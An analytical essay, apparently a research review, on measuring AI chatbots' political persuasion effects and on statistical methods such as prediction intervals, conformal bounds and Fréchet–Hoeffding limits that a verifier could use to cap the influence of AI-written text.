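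The AI for an American candidate gained votes about equally among the candidate's supporters and opponents, although opponents' preferences moved further. Lin and colleagues suggest that the conversations won over some opponents and made some supporters more willing to vote. After talking with the AI for their own candidate, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher. Neither AI significantly changed this rating among the other candidate's supporters. Most participants had already rated their likelihood at 100, and nearly all the increase came from the rest. In the other two countries, only the AI for Trzaskowski clearly produced such an increase.

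The smaller effects in the United States are consistent with Kalla and Broockman's explanation based on party loyalty. Nationality is a less likely reason, because Lin and colleagues found effects that reached double digits on a 0–100 scale for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

### The number of factual claims

If we knew what makes some conversations more persuasive than others, a verifier could check a text for it, which could help bound the text's influence. The leading candidate is claim density, the number of claims that a fact-checker could examine. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from the conversations in their 2025 study. On a sample, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

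The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence moved agreement by 10.6 percentage points (pp), compared with 8.3 pp for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories, appealing to participants' moral values and drawing out their views were less effective. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 pp of persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between all the conditions in the experiments.

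In the comparison with human experts, persuaders who made more claims also had larger effects almost always (R² = 0.89 across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was small enough to be due to chance.

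Neither study randomised the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change a text's length, tone and structure, any of which might make it more persuasive. Each additional claim may also add less than the one before. When the researchers slowed the AI down, it made about 12 claims instead of 37. At 0.3 pp per claim, its effect should have fallen by 7.5 pp, but it fell by only 4.2 pp. This is a rough check, because the two studies may not have counted claims the same way.

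*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that making more claims makes a model more persuasive. It tested an information strategy from the 2025 experiments on newer models and found no overall benefit. The strategy appeared to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 raised the share of people who supported its position by 11.0 percentage points with the strategy and 20.4 points without it. When a second model rated the conversations, the amount of evidence in a conversation had almost no relation to the change in opinion. Opinions changed much more in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition. These findings are also correlational, since a model may suggest a petition only to someone it is already persuading.

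Results from Canada suggest the opposite. When Lin and colleagues told the AI arguing for Poilievre not to use facts, his support rose by 2.5 percentage points after the conversation, compared with 7.2 without that instruction. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general. The conflicting results probably mean that the value of facts depends on the model, and that a limit on claims would reduce the influence of some systems more than others.

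Removing every false claim from AI-written text would improve what readers learn, but it would not cap the text's influence, because the remaining true claims could still change opinions substantially. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, and the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could rarely tell when their partner was making things up.

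### Why advertising effects are not directly comparable

The average conversation in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by 9.4 pp, while the average advertisement that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved vote choice by 0.7 pp. The ratio of these effects, about 13, is a misleading measure of how much more persuasive AI is, because the first effect is on agreement with a policy, often one that participants had thought little about, and the second is on the choice between presidential candidates.

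Chen and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that immigrants without legal status should be allowed to pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Other participants talked with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy. For a proposal to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, which the models opposed, Chen and colleagues used an earlier experiment to estimate the effect of a campaign advertisement, adjusting for differences between the two samples. The table also includes vote choices from the American election studies.

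| Outcome | Conversation with AI | Advertisement or advocacy video |
|---|---|---|
| Share supporting lower college fees for these immigrants | 20.3 pp | 13.5 pp |
| Share opposing the higher minimum wage | 13.6 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Share choosing the promoted US presidential candidate | 2.1 pp (Harris), 1.4 pp (Trump) | 0.7 pp |

On the same outcome, the AI's effect was 1.5 to 3 times as large as the video's. The last row is the least reliable because it compares changes during a conversation in 2024 with a randomised comparison from 2016 whose margin of error includes zero. Using the advertisement's minimum wage figure before the adjustment, 9.7 pp, would reduce the AI's advantage to about 1.4 times. But the effect depends far more on the outcome than on the persuader. A short video moved opinion on college fees about 19 times as far as an average advertisement moved presidential votes. A bound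 based on election advertising would therefore be too low even for policy texts by human writers.

An earlier study by Kalla and others found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign material in a similar setting. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to newer models. This is plausible, but they compared each model with only one video or advertisement per issue, and a more persuasive one might have narrowed the gap.

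Even studies of policy opinion use different scales. Hackenburg's experiments average positions between 0 and 100. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on five levels, but counted only whether a participant ended up on the side the AI supported. Suppose that 10 people out of 100 move from the middle of a five-level scale to "somewhat agree". The share in support rises by 10 pp, but the average position, with the levels spaced evenly from 0 to 100, rises by only 2.5 pp. If the same 10 people had moved from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", the average would also rise by 2.5 pp, but the share in support would not change. No fixed factor converts one measure into the other, so a specification has to state which measure it limits.

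In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in late 2025, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share on its side by 18.7 pp, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The direction of the argument made a larger difference. Claude's effect was 26.2 pp when it argued for the liberal position and 11.8 pp when it argued for the conservative one. Different people heard the two arguments, so the models may have been better at arguing one side, or conservative participants may have been easier to persuade. The differences across two issues and two directions were many times the between-message spread of 0.3 to 1.4 pp that Hewitt and colleagues found among campaign videos, so a forecast for a third issue would be very uncertain.

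Attention helps explain why chatbots and videos in paid surveys do so much better than leaflets and phone calls in real campaigns, but it cannot explain why a chatbot does better than a video in the same survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey.

A conversation also gives the persuader more time. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and participants also had to type replies. The video lasted at most a minute and had two thirds of the chatbot's effect on views about college fees. Some of the AI's advantage may come from saying more, but none of these experiments compared a chatbot with a human message of the same length and duration under the same conditions as advertising.

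Participants may also respond to knowing that somebody is trying to persuade them. They knew this in the election experiments, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. This could make people resist, in which case an AI that seemed to be giving neutral advice would have more influence than the experiments suggest. It could also make them report a change of mind out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness cannot be the whole explanation, since part of the AI's effect remained months after the conversation. But that part was small, so politeness might still explain some of the immediate effect.

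People's beliefs about an AI's politics also affect how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (16% to 40%). They also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

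The fall of 1.20 points, or 30 points on a 0–100 scale, probably overstates the conversation's effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed agreement, some of whom would have given a lower answer the second time anyway, and the study had no comparison group without a conversation. The estimate of the warning's effect is more reliable because the researchers assigned the warning at random. If 0.2 points of the fall in both groups would have happened without a conversation, the warning reduced the conversation's effect by 34% rather than 28%.

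An upper bound can rely on this kind of scepticism only if every reader shares it. Also, no group in the experiment believed ChatGPT was on their side, and readers who believe that might be easier to persuade than any of those tested.

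## From past averages to a bound on the next text

Knowing the effects of several hundred past messages does not by itself limit the effect of an untested message. The random-effects model that Hewitt and colleagues used to measure how much advertisements differ in their effects can also be used to predict the effect of a new message. It treats each message's true effect as a draw from a population of effects with mean μ and spread τ. If the new message's effect comes from the same population, μ and τ determine the likely size of its average effect on readers.

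### The random-effects model

Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, write the model as two statements about message k:

Yₖ ~ N(θₖ, σₖ²)

θₖ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The upper line describes the experiment, whose estimate Yₖ differs from the true effect θₖ by sampling error with variance σₖ². The lower line describes the population of messages, whose true effects come from N(μ, τ²). The model's exchangeability assumption is that the next message's true effect also comes from this distribution.

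Two different intervals follow from the model. If SE is the standard error of the estimated mean, the usual 95% versions are

confidence interval for the mean: μ ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval for the next effect: μ ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution. It is close to 1.96 when there are many messages and larger when there are few.

For the 2018 races below presidential level, μ is 2.27 pp on the 0–100 scale of vote likelihood and τ is 1.42 pp. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 2.9 pp, and the prediction interval runs from about −0.6 to 5.2 pp. Testing thousands more advertisements would shrink the confidence interval to almost nothing but would barely narrow the prediction interval, because that interval also covers real differences between advertisements.

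The two intervals can also lead to different conclusions. Noma and Schwarzer reanalysed six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, in which the treatment reduced risk on average. But every prediction interval they calculated included the possibility that the treatment's true effect in the next trial would be nil or harmful.

### A one-in-a-thousand ceiling

A safety specification needs only the upper end of the range and would probably require an error rate well below 5%. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If μ and τ were known exactly, the 99.9% upper bound on the next message's effect would be μ + 3.09τ.

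For the 2020 presidential advertisements (μ = 0.85, τ = 0.34) the bound is 1.9 pp, and for the 2018 advertisements it is 6.7 pp. The rounded values in the text of Hewitt and colleagues' article give 1.7 and 6.9 pp instead. The bound triples any error in τ, so even small rounding differences change it. The table shows the bound under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption about the true effects | 99.9% bound, 2020 presidential | 99.9% bound, 2018 |
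|---|---|---|
| Normal, with τ as estimated | 1.9 pp | 6.7 pp |
| Normal, with τ at the top of its 95% interval | 2.4 pp | 8.4 pp |
| Heavier tails (Student's t, three degrees of freedom), same τ | 2.9 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Any distribution with the same μ and τ | 11.6 pp | 47.2 pp |

The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape but raises the multiplier from 3.09 to 31.6. The resulting ceiling of 47 pp would be useless for most purposes, so nearly all the precision of the 6.7 pp bound comes from assuming normality. The 2018 data cannot confirm that assumption in the tail, because only about 90 of that year's advertisements had a measure of vote likelihood, and 90 advertisements contain on average 0.09 one-in-a-thousand cases. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) warns that all the standard prediction intervals assume that true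 effects are normally distributed, which may be false in practice.

Estimates of τ can also differ greatly between data sets. The 2 pp spread in vote choice that Coppock and colleagues estimated for 2016 gives a bound of 6.9 pp, more than three times the bound for presidential advertisements in 2020. But their data are compatible with a spread of zero, which would make the bound equal to their average effect of 0.7 pp.

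These problems are worse with few messages. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* found in simulations that the usual interval can contain the next effect much less often than it should, and gives 25 studies as the minimum for validity. The multiplier t, which allows for some of the uncertainty, is about 3.2 for a one-sided 99.9% bound with 90 messages, 4.5 with ten and 10.2 with five. Many experiments on language models have thousands of participants, but if the unit is the model or the issue, their number of units is at the lower end of that range.

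Noma and Schwarzer allow for uncertainty in τ more directly. Their method draws plausible values of τ and then of μ given that τ, and uses them to simulate the effect of a new study. It repeats this 5,000 times and uses the range of simulated effects as the interval. In simulations with few studies, the interval contained the new effect about as often as intended, but was modestly wider. Because they tested 95% intervals and kept the assumption of normality, their results provide little support for a 99.9% bound.

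### Counting past effects

Exchangeability gives a bound without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose researchers know the true effects of n past messages, and the next message is exchangeable with them. Each of the n + 1 effects is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that the next effect exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this probability.

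With 617 advertisements, that probability is at most 1/618, or 0.16%. This is still too few for 99.9% confidence, which requires 999 past effects. The archive is also effectively smaller than 617, because about 60 of the advertisements had no measure of vote likelihood and the rest come from elections with different average effects. For a race like those of 2018, only the 90 or so advertisements from that year are clearly comparable, which raises the maximum probability to about 1.1%.

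The figure of 1/(n + 1) is also an average over all the archives researchers might have collected. In an unlucky archive, the largest effect may be low, so new messages exceed it more often than this average. If messages are independent draws, researchers need 2,995 of them to be 95% confident that the next message has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the largest effect in their archive.

The bound also does not cover many new texts at once. If a system writes m more texts, the chance that at least one exceeds the largest of the n past effects can be as high as m/(n + m). After 617 new texts, which an AI system can write in minutes, that chance could be one half even if nobody deliberately selects persuasive texts.

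Another problem with the counting argument is that experiments only estimate true effects. Suppose all 617 advertisements had a true effect of exactly 1 pp and each experiment had a standard error of 2 pp. The largest estimate would typically be about 7 pp, so a bound based on it would be about seven times too high.

Noise can also make the bound too low, because the experiment may have underestimated the effect of the strongest past message. If sampling errors are symmetric and independent, each estimate has an even chance of being at or above the true effect, so about half of the estimates should be. Comparing the next effect with these alone gives a probability of at most 2/(n + 1) that it exceeds the largest estimate, or 0.32% for 617 messages. This figure is optimistic for Hewitt and colleagues' archive, because advertisements in the same experiment share one comparison group, so their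 errors are not independent. If that group happens to favour the candidate, all the advertisements in the experiment look weaker than they are.

### Conformal prediction

Counting gives the same bound for a two-line reminder and a long argument. Conformal prediction keeps the counting argument but uses what is known about each case to give a tighter bound. Kaul and Gordon (2024), in *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data*, describe its central idea as the assumption that a future trial's prediction error is unlikely to be extreme compared with past errors.

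In a made-up example, researchers use one set of experiments to build a rule that predicts a text's effect from its length and subject. They then apply the rule to 99 other texts and record how far each true effect exceeds the prediction. The 95th smallest of these errors is 3 pp. For a new text with a predicted effect of 5 pp, the 95% bound is 8 pp, because the new error has at most a 5% chance of being among the five largest of 100. If the rule predicts poorly, the errors are larger and the bound is higher, but the bound still holds. For campaign videos, using such a rule would probably lower the bound only slightly, since Hewitt and colleagues found that visible features predict little of the variation.

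Kaul and Gordon also handle noisy estimates of effects. One of their algorithms computes an interval for every set of true effects that is plausible given the estimates and reports the worst one. Another computes an interval for the next trial's noisy estimate, then removes part of the width that is due to noise. They conclude that the approach is feasible with few trials only if those trials are large. Many persuasion experiments are small, with a few hundred people per message.

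The unit of counting also matters. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that studies are exchangeable from the stronger assumption that individuals are exchangeable across studies. If the unit is the model, all participants who read one model's texts count as a single case.

When new cases differ from the old ones, researchers can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. According to the same work, this weighted version keeps its guarantee only if the weights equal the true likelihood ratio. For persuasion, that ratio would be how much more often a given kind of text occurs among the new system's outputs than in past experiments. Nobody knows this ratio for a new AI system. If the system writes texts unlike any in the experiments, there are no past cases to reweight.

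A bound can fail after even a modest change of setting. The 99.9% bound from the 2020 presidential advertisements was 1.9 pp. The same company tested advertisements for lower-level races that year, and their effects had a mean of 1.18 pp and a spread of 0.47 pp. About 6% of those advertisements would exceed 1.9 pp, which is 60 times the intended error rate of 0.1%. About 60% of the 2018 advertisements would exceed it, though that year's average is less reliable.

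### A bound from debaters, tested on AI

The comparison of human and AI persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues allows a more demanding test, because the issues and the scale of policy agreement were the same for every persuader. Imagine a verifier that knew only the elite debaters' results and had to set a ceiling for the next persuader. The debaters' mean effect was 8.3 pp. The fitted spread between them was zero, so Hackenburg and colleagues substituted the spread pooled across the groups of human persuaders, which was 0.7 pp. The 99.9% bound is then

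8.3 + 3.09 × 0.7 ≈ 10.5 pp.

Unrestricted AI moved agreement by about 13.9 percentage points. By this calculation, its average effect was eight standard deviations above the debaters' mean, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain.

The spread is the weakest part of the calculation. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's effect well, so a fitted spread of zero is poor evidence that all the debaters were equally persuasive. Allowing for heavier tails raises the bound to only 12.4 pp. But the tournament winners seem to have varied more, since Hackenburg and colleagues' results imply a spread of about 2.1 pp among them. If the debaters varied that much, the bound would be about 15 pp and the AI's average would fall below it. Even then, treating the AI as another debater would be misleading, because fewer than one debater in 200 would reach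 the AI's average of 13.9 pp.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a prediction in the opposite direction, estimating a probability below 0.1% that a new human persuader would have a larger effect than the AI. The highest estimate for any group was 0.09%, for the tournament winners. This figure also depends on assuming a normal distribution. With the heavier-tailed distribution used above and the same spread, it would be about 0.6%.

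Counting gives a similar answer. None of the 318 estimates for human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. These estimates cover 275 people, because the 43 coached debaters each appear twice. If the next person came from the same mix, the probability that they would exceed the AI's average would be at most 1/276, or about 0.4%, ignoring noise. The experiments support the claim that such a person would be rare, but the more precise figure of "below 0.1%" comes from the fitted curve.

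The debaters' bound failed because it was estimated from humans and then applied to AI. A larger sample of debaters would have given better estimates of their mean and spread, and made the verifier more confident in a bound that didn't apply. The counting bound would have failed for the same reason, because the change from humans to AI broke its only assumption, exchangeability.

A verifier that expected new kinds of persuader could treat each kind as one case. The five human groups had mean effects between 4.7 and 9.7 pp. With five cases, the multiplier is 10.2 and the 99.9% bound is roughly 26 pp. That bound would have covered the AI's effect, but it is too high to be very useful. It also assumes that AI is a random draw from the same population as canvassers and debaters, and nothing in the human data supports that assumption.

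### AI at human speed

A developer could restrict the AI until it resembles the persuaders already measured, instead of widening the bound to cover it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested such a restriction in their second study by limiting the AI's message length and response speed to those of the elite debaters.

The delay was simple to control. The software drew each waiting time from a distribution with a target of 92 seconds. Message length was harder, because models followed instructions about it only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reset each model's target every day so that its average over the whole study would match the debaters' average of about 51 words. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the rest would be

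(51 − 0.5 × 60) / (1 − 0.5) = 42 words.

The restricted AI averaged 55 words per message with a delay of 92 seconds. The coached debaters averaged 59 words and 110 seconds. The method matched averages and put no hard limit on any single message.

The restricted AI and the coached debaters had the same estimated effect on policy agreement (difference 0.0 pp, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 pp, to about 9.7 pp, which is below the 10.5 pp bound from the elite debaters. The restricted AI may have persuaded less because participants found its arguments worse and felt they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well understood they felt fell by roughly half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

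This is encouraging for restricting a system's output. Length and delay are easy to measure and enforce, unlike honesty or good intentions. A limit on them might also still work after a model update, because if most of the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, a better model under the same limit may be only slightly more persuasive.

However, matching two visible features doesn't make the AI exchangeable with human debaters. It may still use different arguments or words, and these differences could matter more on other subjects. The restriction also didn't equalise the total amount of text. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the restricted AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, so at their average message lengths the AI wrote about 350 words and a debater about 280. A limit on each message would need to be combined with a limit on the whole conversation.

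The restricted AI and the coached debaters also tied only on average. A 99.9% bound depends on the spread and the tail, and two groups of persuaders with the same mean can differ in both. With a margin of 1.6 pp, the restricted AI could also be somewhat more persuasive on average.

The models had little opportunity to adapt to the restriction. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to persuade by providing information, a strategy that had worked well when they could write at length. A model trained to make the best use of 50 words might choose a different one. The study measured opinions on ten British policy issues, and the restricted AI was not included in the experiment on donations. It is unknown whether short, slow messages would also limit the AI's influence on donations or votes.

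### How a verifier could use the bound

A bound based on a restricted system would be conditional. For example, the probability that a named model's average effect on agreement exceeds 12 percentage points might be at most 0.1%, provided that the model talks with adults about policy, writes no more than 50 words per message and 300 per conversation, and waits at least 90 seconds before each reply. These numbers are illustrative, and the developer would have to establish the actual ones by testing that system on many issues. Humans would then no longer be the reference class, and the restrictions would serve to keep later outputs similar to the tested ones.

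This fits how Bengio and colleagues propose to use bounds on harm. Their verifier checks each candidate output while the system is running and rejects it if the upper bound on its probability of harm is above an accepted level. Here the verifier would check the conditions before each message is sent. It could count words and impose the delay mechanically, but it would need a classifier to identify the subject. If a condition failed, the bound would no longer apply, so the verifier could shorten the message or withhold it.

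The verifier also has to allow for the bound's assumptions being wrong. If the bound has an error rate α when its assumptions hold, and they fail with probability ε, the total probability of exceeding the limit is at most α + ε. With α at 0.1% and ε at 5%, the total is at most 5.1%. Lowering α to 0.01% would only reduce this to 5.01%, so better evidence for exchangeability would help far more than a more extreme quantile.

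Bengio and colleagues' rule for choosing between theories can account for the same doubt. Suppose that under one theory, the next text belongs to the reference class and has a 0.1% probability of exceeding the limit. Under a rival theory, the system is a new kind of persuader and the probability is 50%. If the rival theory has a posterior probability of 5%, multiplying each theory's posterior by its predicted probability of harm gives 0.025 for the rival and 0.00095 for the other. The rule uses the theory with the larger product, so its estimate is 50%, and the estimate drops to 0.1% only when the rival's posterior falls below about one in 500.

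Tests of the restricted system can bring this about. If effects could be measured without error, five independent texts that all stayed within the limit would be enough to reject this rival. Rejecting a rival that predicted that only 10% of texts exceed the limit would take 16. A rival that predicted 1% would never be selected, because its product is smaller than 0.00095. The verifier would then report 0.1% even if that rival were true, because the rule's guarantee applies only after enough data. An update to the model could bring any of these rivals back, so the developer would have to repeat the tests before relying on the bound again.

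## Why a small average does not bound the effect on individuals

Experiments on past messages may help a verifier bound the average effect of the next message. But the verifier could know that average exactly and still not know how many readers changed their minds.

### Four kinds of reader

Suppose that, leaving sampling error aside, exactly 50% of people would vote for a candidate without seeing an advertisement and exactly 50.7% would after seeing it. The 50% is invented, but the difference of 0.7 percentage points is the average effect on vote choice that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found in 2016. The control group shows how people vote without the advertisement, and the other group shows how they vote with it. Neither group shows how any one person would vote in both cases, because each person is observed in only one.

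Every reader belongs to one of four kinds. Two very different mixtures of these kinds produce the same percentages.

| Without the advertisement | With it | Fewest readers changed | Most readers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Supports | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| Opposes | Opposes | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Opposes | Supports (won over) | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Supports | Opposes (driven away) | 0.0% | 49.3% |

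The limits follow from counting. Everybody driven away would have supported the candidate without the advertisement, so this group cannot exceed the 50% who support him in the control group. Its members also oppose him after seeing the advertisement, so it cannot exceed the 49.3% who do. If p₀ is the share in support without the text and p₁ the share with it,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share driven away ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

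share won over = share driven away + (p₁ − p₀)

The advertisement may have won over between 0.7% and 50% of readers and driven away between 0% and 49.3%. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The total share of readers changed, in either direction, is between 0.7% and 99.3%. The average effect therefore sets a lower limit on that share but barely restricts how large it could be.

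Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the share of people whom a change makes worse off, such as website users who would have clicked on the old version of a page but don't click on the new one. He proves that even an experiment with unlimited data cannot determine this share, unless people's recorded characteristics perfectly predict what they would do under one of the two versions.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with drugs. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%. In a second group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The drug raises survival by an average of 60 percentage points in both groups. If half of the unaffected patients would survive either way and half would die either way, then 20% of each group survive without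 the drug and 80% with it, so a trial that recorded only survival could not distinguish the two groups.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the upper limits require extreme patterns. The advertisement could drive away 49.3% of readers only if nobody opposed the candidate both with and without it, which is absurd in a presidential election. But an advertisement that won over 10% of readers and drove away 9.3% would not require such an extreme pattern, and it would change about 28 times as many readers as the average effect suggests.

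The bounds are much tighter for uncommon actions. If 2% of people would sign a petition without reading a text and 2.7% would sign after reading it, the text can have won over at most 2.7% and put off at most 2%. The first limit holds because a text cannot cause more people to act than the number who act, so finding it doesn't require a control group. For rare and severe harms, though, the number who act is hard to measure.

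### The persuasion rate

Economists often report a persuasion rate, which looks more like a count of individuals. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define it as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded:

persuasion rate = average effect / (difference in exposure × share not already persuaded)

The difference in exposure is the share of the treated group who received the message, minus the share of the control group who did. In the advertising example, everybody in the treated group saw the advertisement and half of them were not already persuaded, so the persuasion rate is 0.7 / (1 × 0.5) = 1.4%. The persuasion rate can be far larger than the average effect. In a 1998 congressional election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by 2.4 percentage points, from 44.8% to 47.2%. Canvassers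 reached only 27% of the households they were assigned, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6%.

Their derivation allows the message to move only people who are not yet persuaded, so it implicitly assumes monotonicity, meaning that the message stops nobody from acting. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) makes this assumption explicit and defines the true persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that she would not act without it. Even if everybody in the treated group and nobody in the control group receives the message, the formula gives this probability only under monotonicity. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) calls monotonicity plausible for persuasive messages, and shows that without it the rate can only be placed within Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For the advertisement, those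 bounds run from 1.4% to 100%.

Monotonicity, the assumption that a text drives nobody away, is partly testable because it implies that the average effect is not negative in any group of readers. In the 2016 experiments, pro-Republican advertisements moved Democrats' vote choice an estimated 2.3 percentage points in the opposite direction to the one intended, but the standard error was 1.5 points, so this may be noise. A clearly negative average in any group would refute the assumption, but positive averages in every group would not confirm it, because each group could still contain some people who moved the other way.

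The formula can also give too high a rate when a message reaches only part of the treated group. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe mailers that raise turnout by 1 pp and reach 10% of a population in which 80% would vote anyway. The formula gives 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50%. If the mailers happened to reach only people who would not have voted, 10% of those reached changed their behaviour, and the formula overstates the rate fivefold. For an upper bound, this error is safer than ignoring people who move the other way, which can understate the number of readers changed.

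### Opinions on a scale

Many AI experiments record agreement from 0 to 100, so a specification might limit the share of readers who move by some distance, such as 30 points. The Makarov bounds extend the counting argument to this case. A reader who would answer above 40 without the text, and answers below 70 with it, has moved up by less than 30 points. If most non-readers answer above 40 and most readers answer below 70, many people must do both, and none of them can have moved up by 30. The same argument works for any starting point y, and the best bound uses whichever y excludes the most people:

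share moved up by at least d ≤ 1 − max over y of [F₁(y + d) − F₀(y)]

F₁(y + d) is the share of readers who answer below y + d, and F₀(y) is the share of non-readers who answer at or below y. Kallus proves a version that also uses readers' characteristics.

For example, suppose that answers in both groups are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the text raises the average by 10 points. Up to 69% of readers could then have moved up by at least 30 points, or up to 42% could have moved down by at least 30, though both can't be true at once. The bound falls slowly as the shift gets larger, and up to 16% of readers could have moved up by at least 80 points, which is most of the scale. If the average effect were zero, up to 55% could still have moved up by at least 30 points.

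### Covariates and correlation

Researchers can narrow these ranges with covariates, which are characteristics recorded before anybody reads the text. They calculate the bounds within each group of similar readers and average the results. This requires no assumption beyond random assignment. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that dividing people more finely never widens the true bounds, and that four well-chosen groups are enough to reach the tightest bounds the covariates allow. In practice the division can't be too fine, because small groups give noisy estimates.

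Suppose that half of the readers belong to the candidate's party and half to the other party. Without the advertisement, 95% of readers in his own party and 5% in the other would support him. The advertisement raises support by 0.7 pp in each party. In his own party, only 4.3% oppose him after seeing it, so it drove away at most 4.3%. In the other party, only 5% would have supported him without it, so it drove away at most 5%. The share won over is limited in a similar way, so at most 10% of all readers changed, compared with 99.3% when party is ignored.

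Covariates help this much only when they predict answers well. Party predicts votes well, but few characteristics are likely to predict opinions on an unfamiliar policy as accurately, and AI has had larger effects on policy opinions than on votes. Kallus applied the method to an experiment in France in which unemployed people received standard benefits or counselling from a public or private provider. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without covariates, the data were compatible with the change harming nobody. Adding covariates narrowed the ranges only a little overall, but it raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed above zero, so some people would have been worse off despite the positive average.

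Wu and colleagues narrow the range further with an assumption about the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. People who would support the candidate without the advertisement are probably more likely than others to support him with it, so the correlation should not be negative. If it is not, the share driven away is at most p₀ × (1 − p₁). The table shows the results for the advertisement under several assumptions.

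| Assumption | Won over, at most | Driven away, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment only | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| No negative correlation | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| Party known, as in the example | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Correlation of at least 0.9 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Nobody driven away | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The data are identical in the second, fourth and fifth rows, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumption. Wu and colleagues argue that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for the correlation. Liang and Wu object that such assumptions cannot be tested and that a reasonable range is hard to choose without much background knowledge. Nobody has that experience yet with a new AI system.

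A verifier that requires text to have a good average effect in every group of readers still doesn't limit harm to individuals. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) compared rules for deciding which patients should undergo right heart catheterisation, with a 2% ceiling on the share harmed. Rules that considered only average effects exceeded the ceiling. More pessimistic rules greatly reduced the share harmed but assigned the procedure to far fewer patients. A verifier that used worst-case bounds would probably also have to block many harmless texts.

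### Opponents who changed sides

Researchers can also ask a person's opinion before and after she reads the text. The change in her answer measures the text's effect on her only if she would have repeated her first answer without reading it. A control group that answers twice without reading the text shows how often people change their answers anyway.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders and counted how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI. The share was 24% to 34% with human persuaders, depending on the group, and the AI's lead over them was 16.5 percentage points (12.9 to 20.1). The main article does not report how many opponents changed sides in the control group.

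That number determines the range for how many opponents changed because of the AI. If 10% of opponents in the control group ended up in support, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds imply that the AI won over between 38% and 48% of opponents. If 20% did, the range would be 28% to 48%. The control share was probably no higher than the 24% for the least successful human group, since every human group raised agreement on average. If so, the AI won over at least 24% of initial opponents. The upper limit of 48% holds whatever the control group did. This range is much narrower than the one for the advertisement because the first answer is a covariate, and it predicts the final answer well if few opponents change sides without persuasion.

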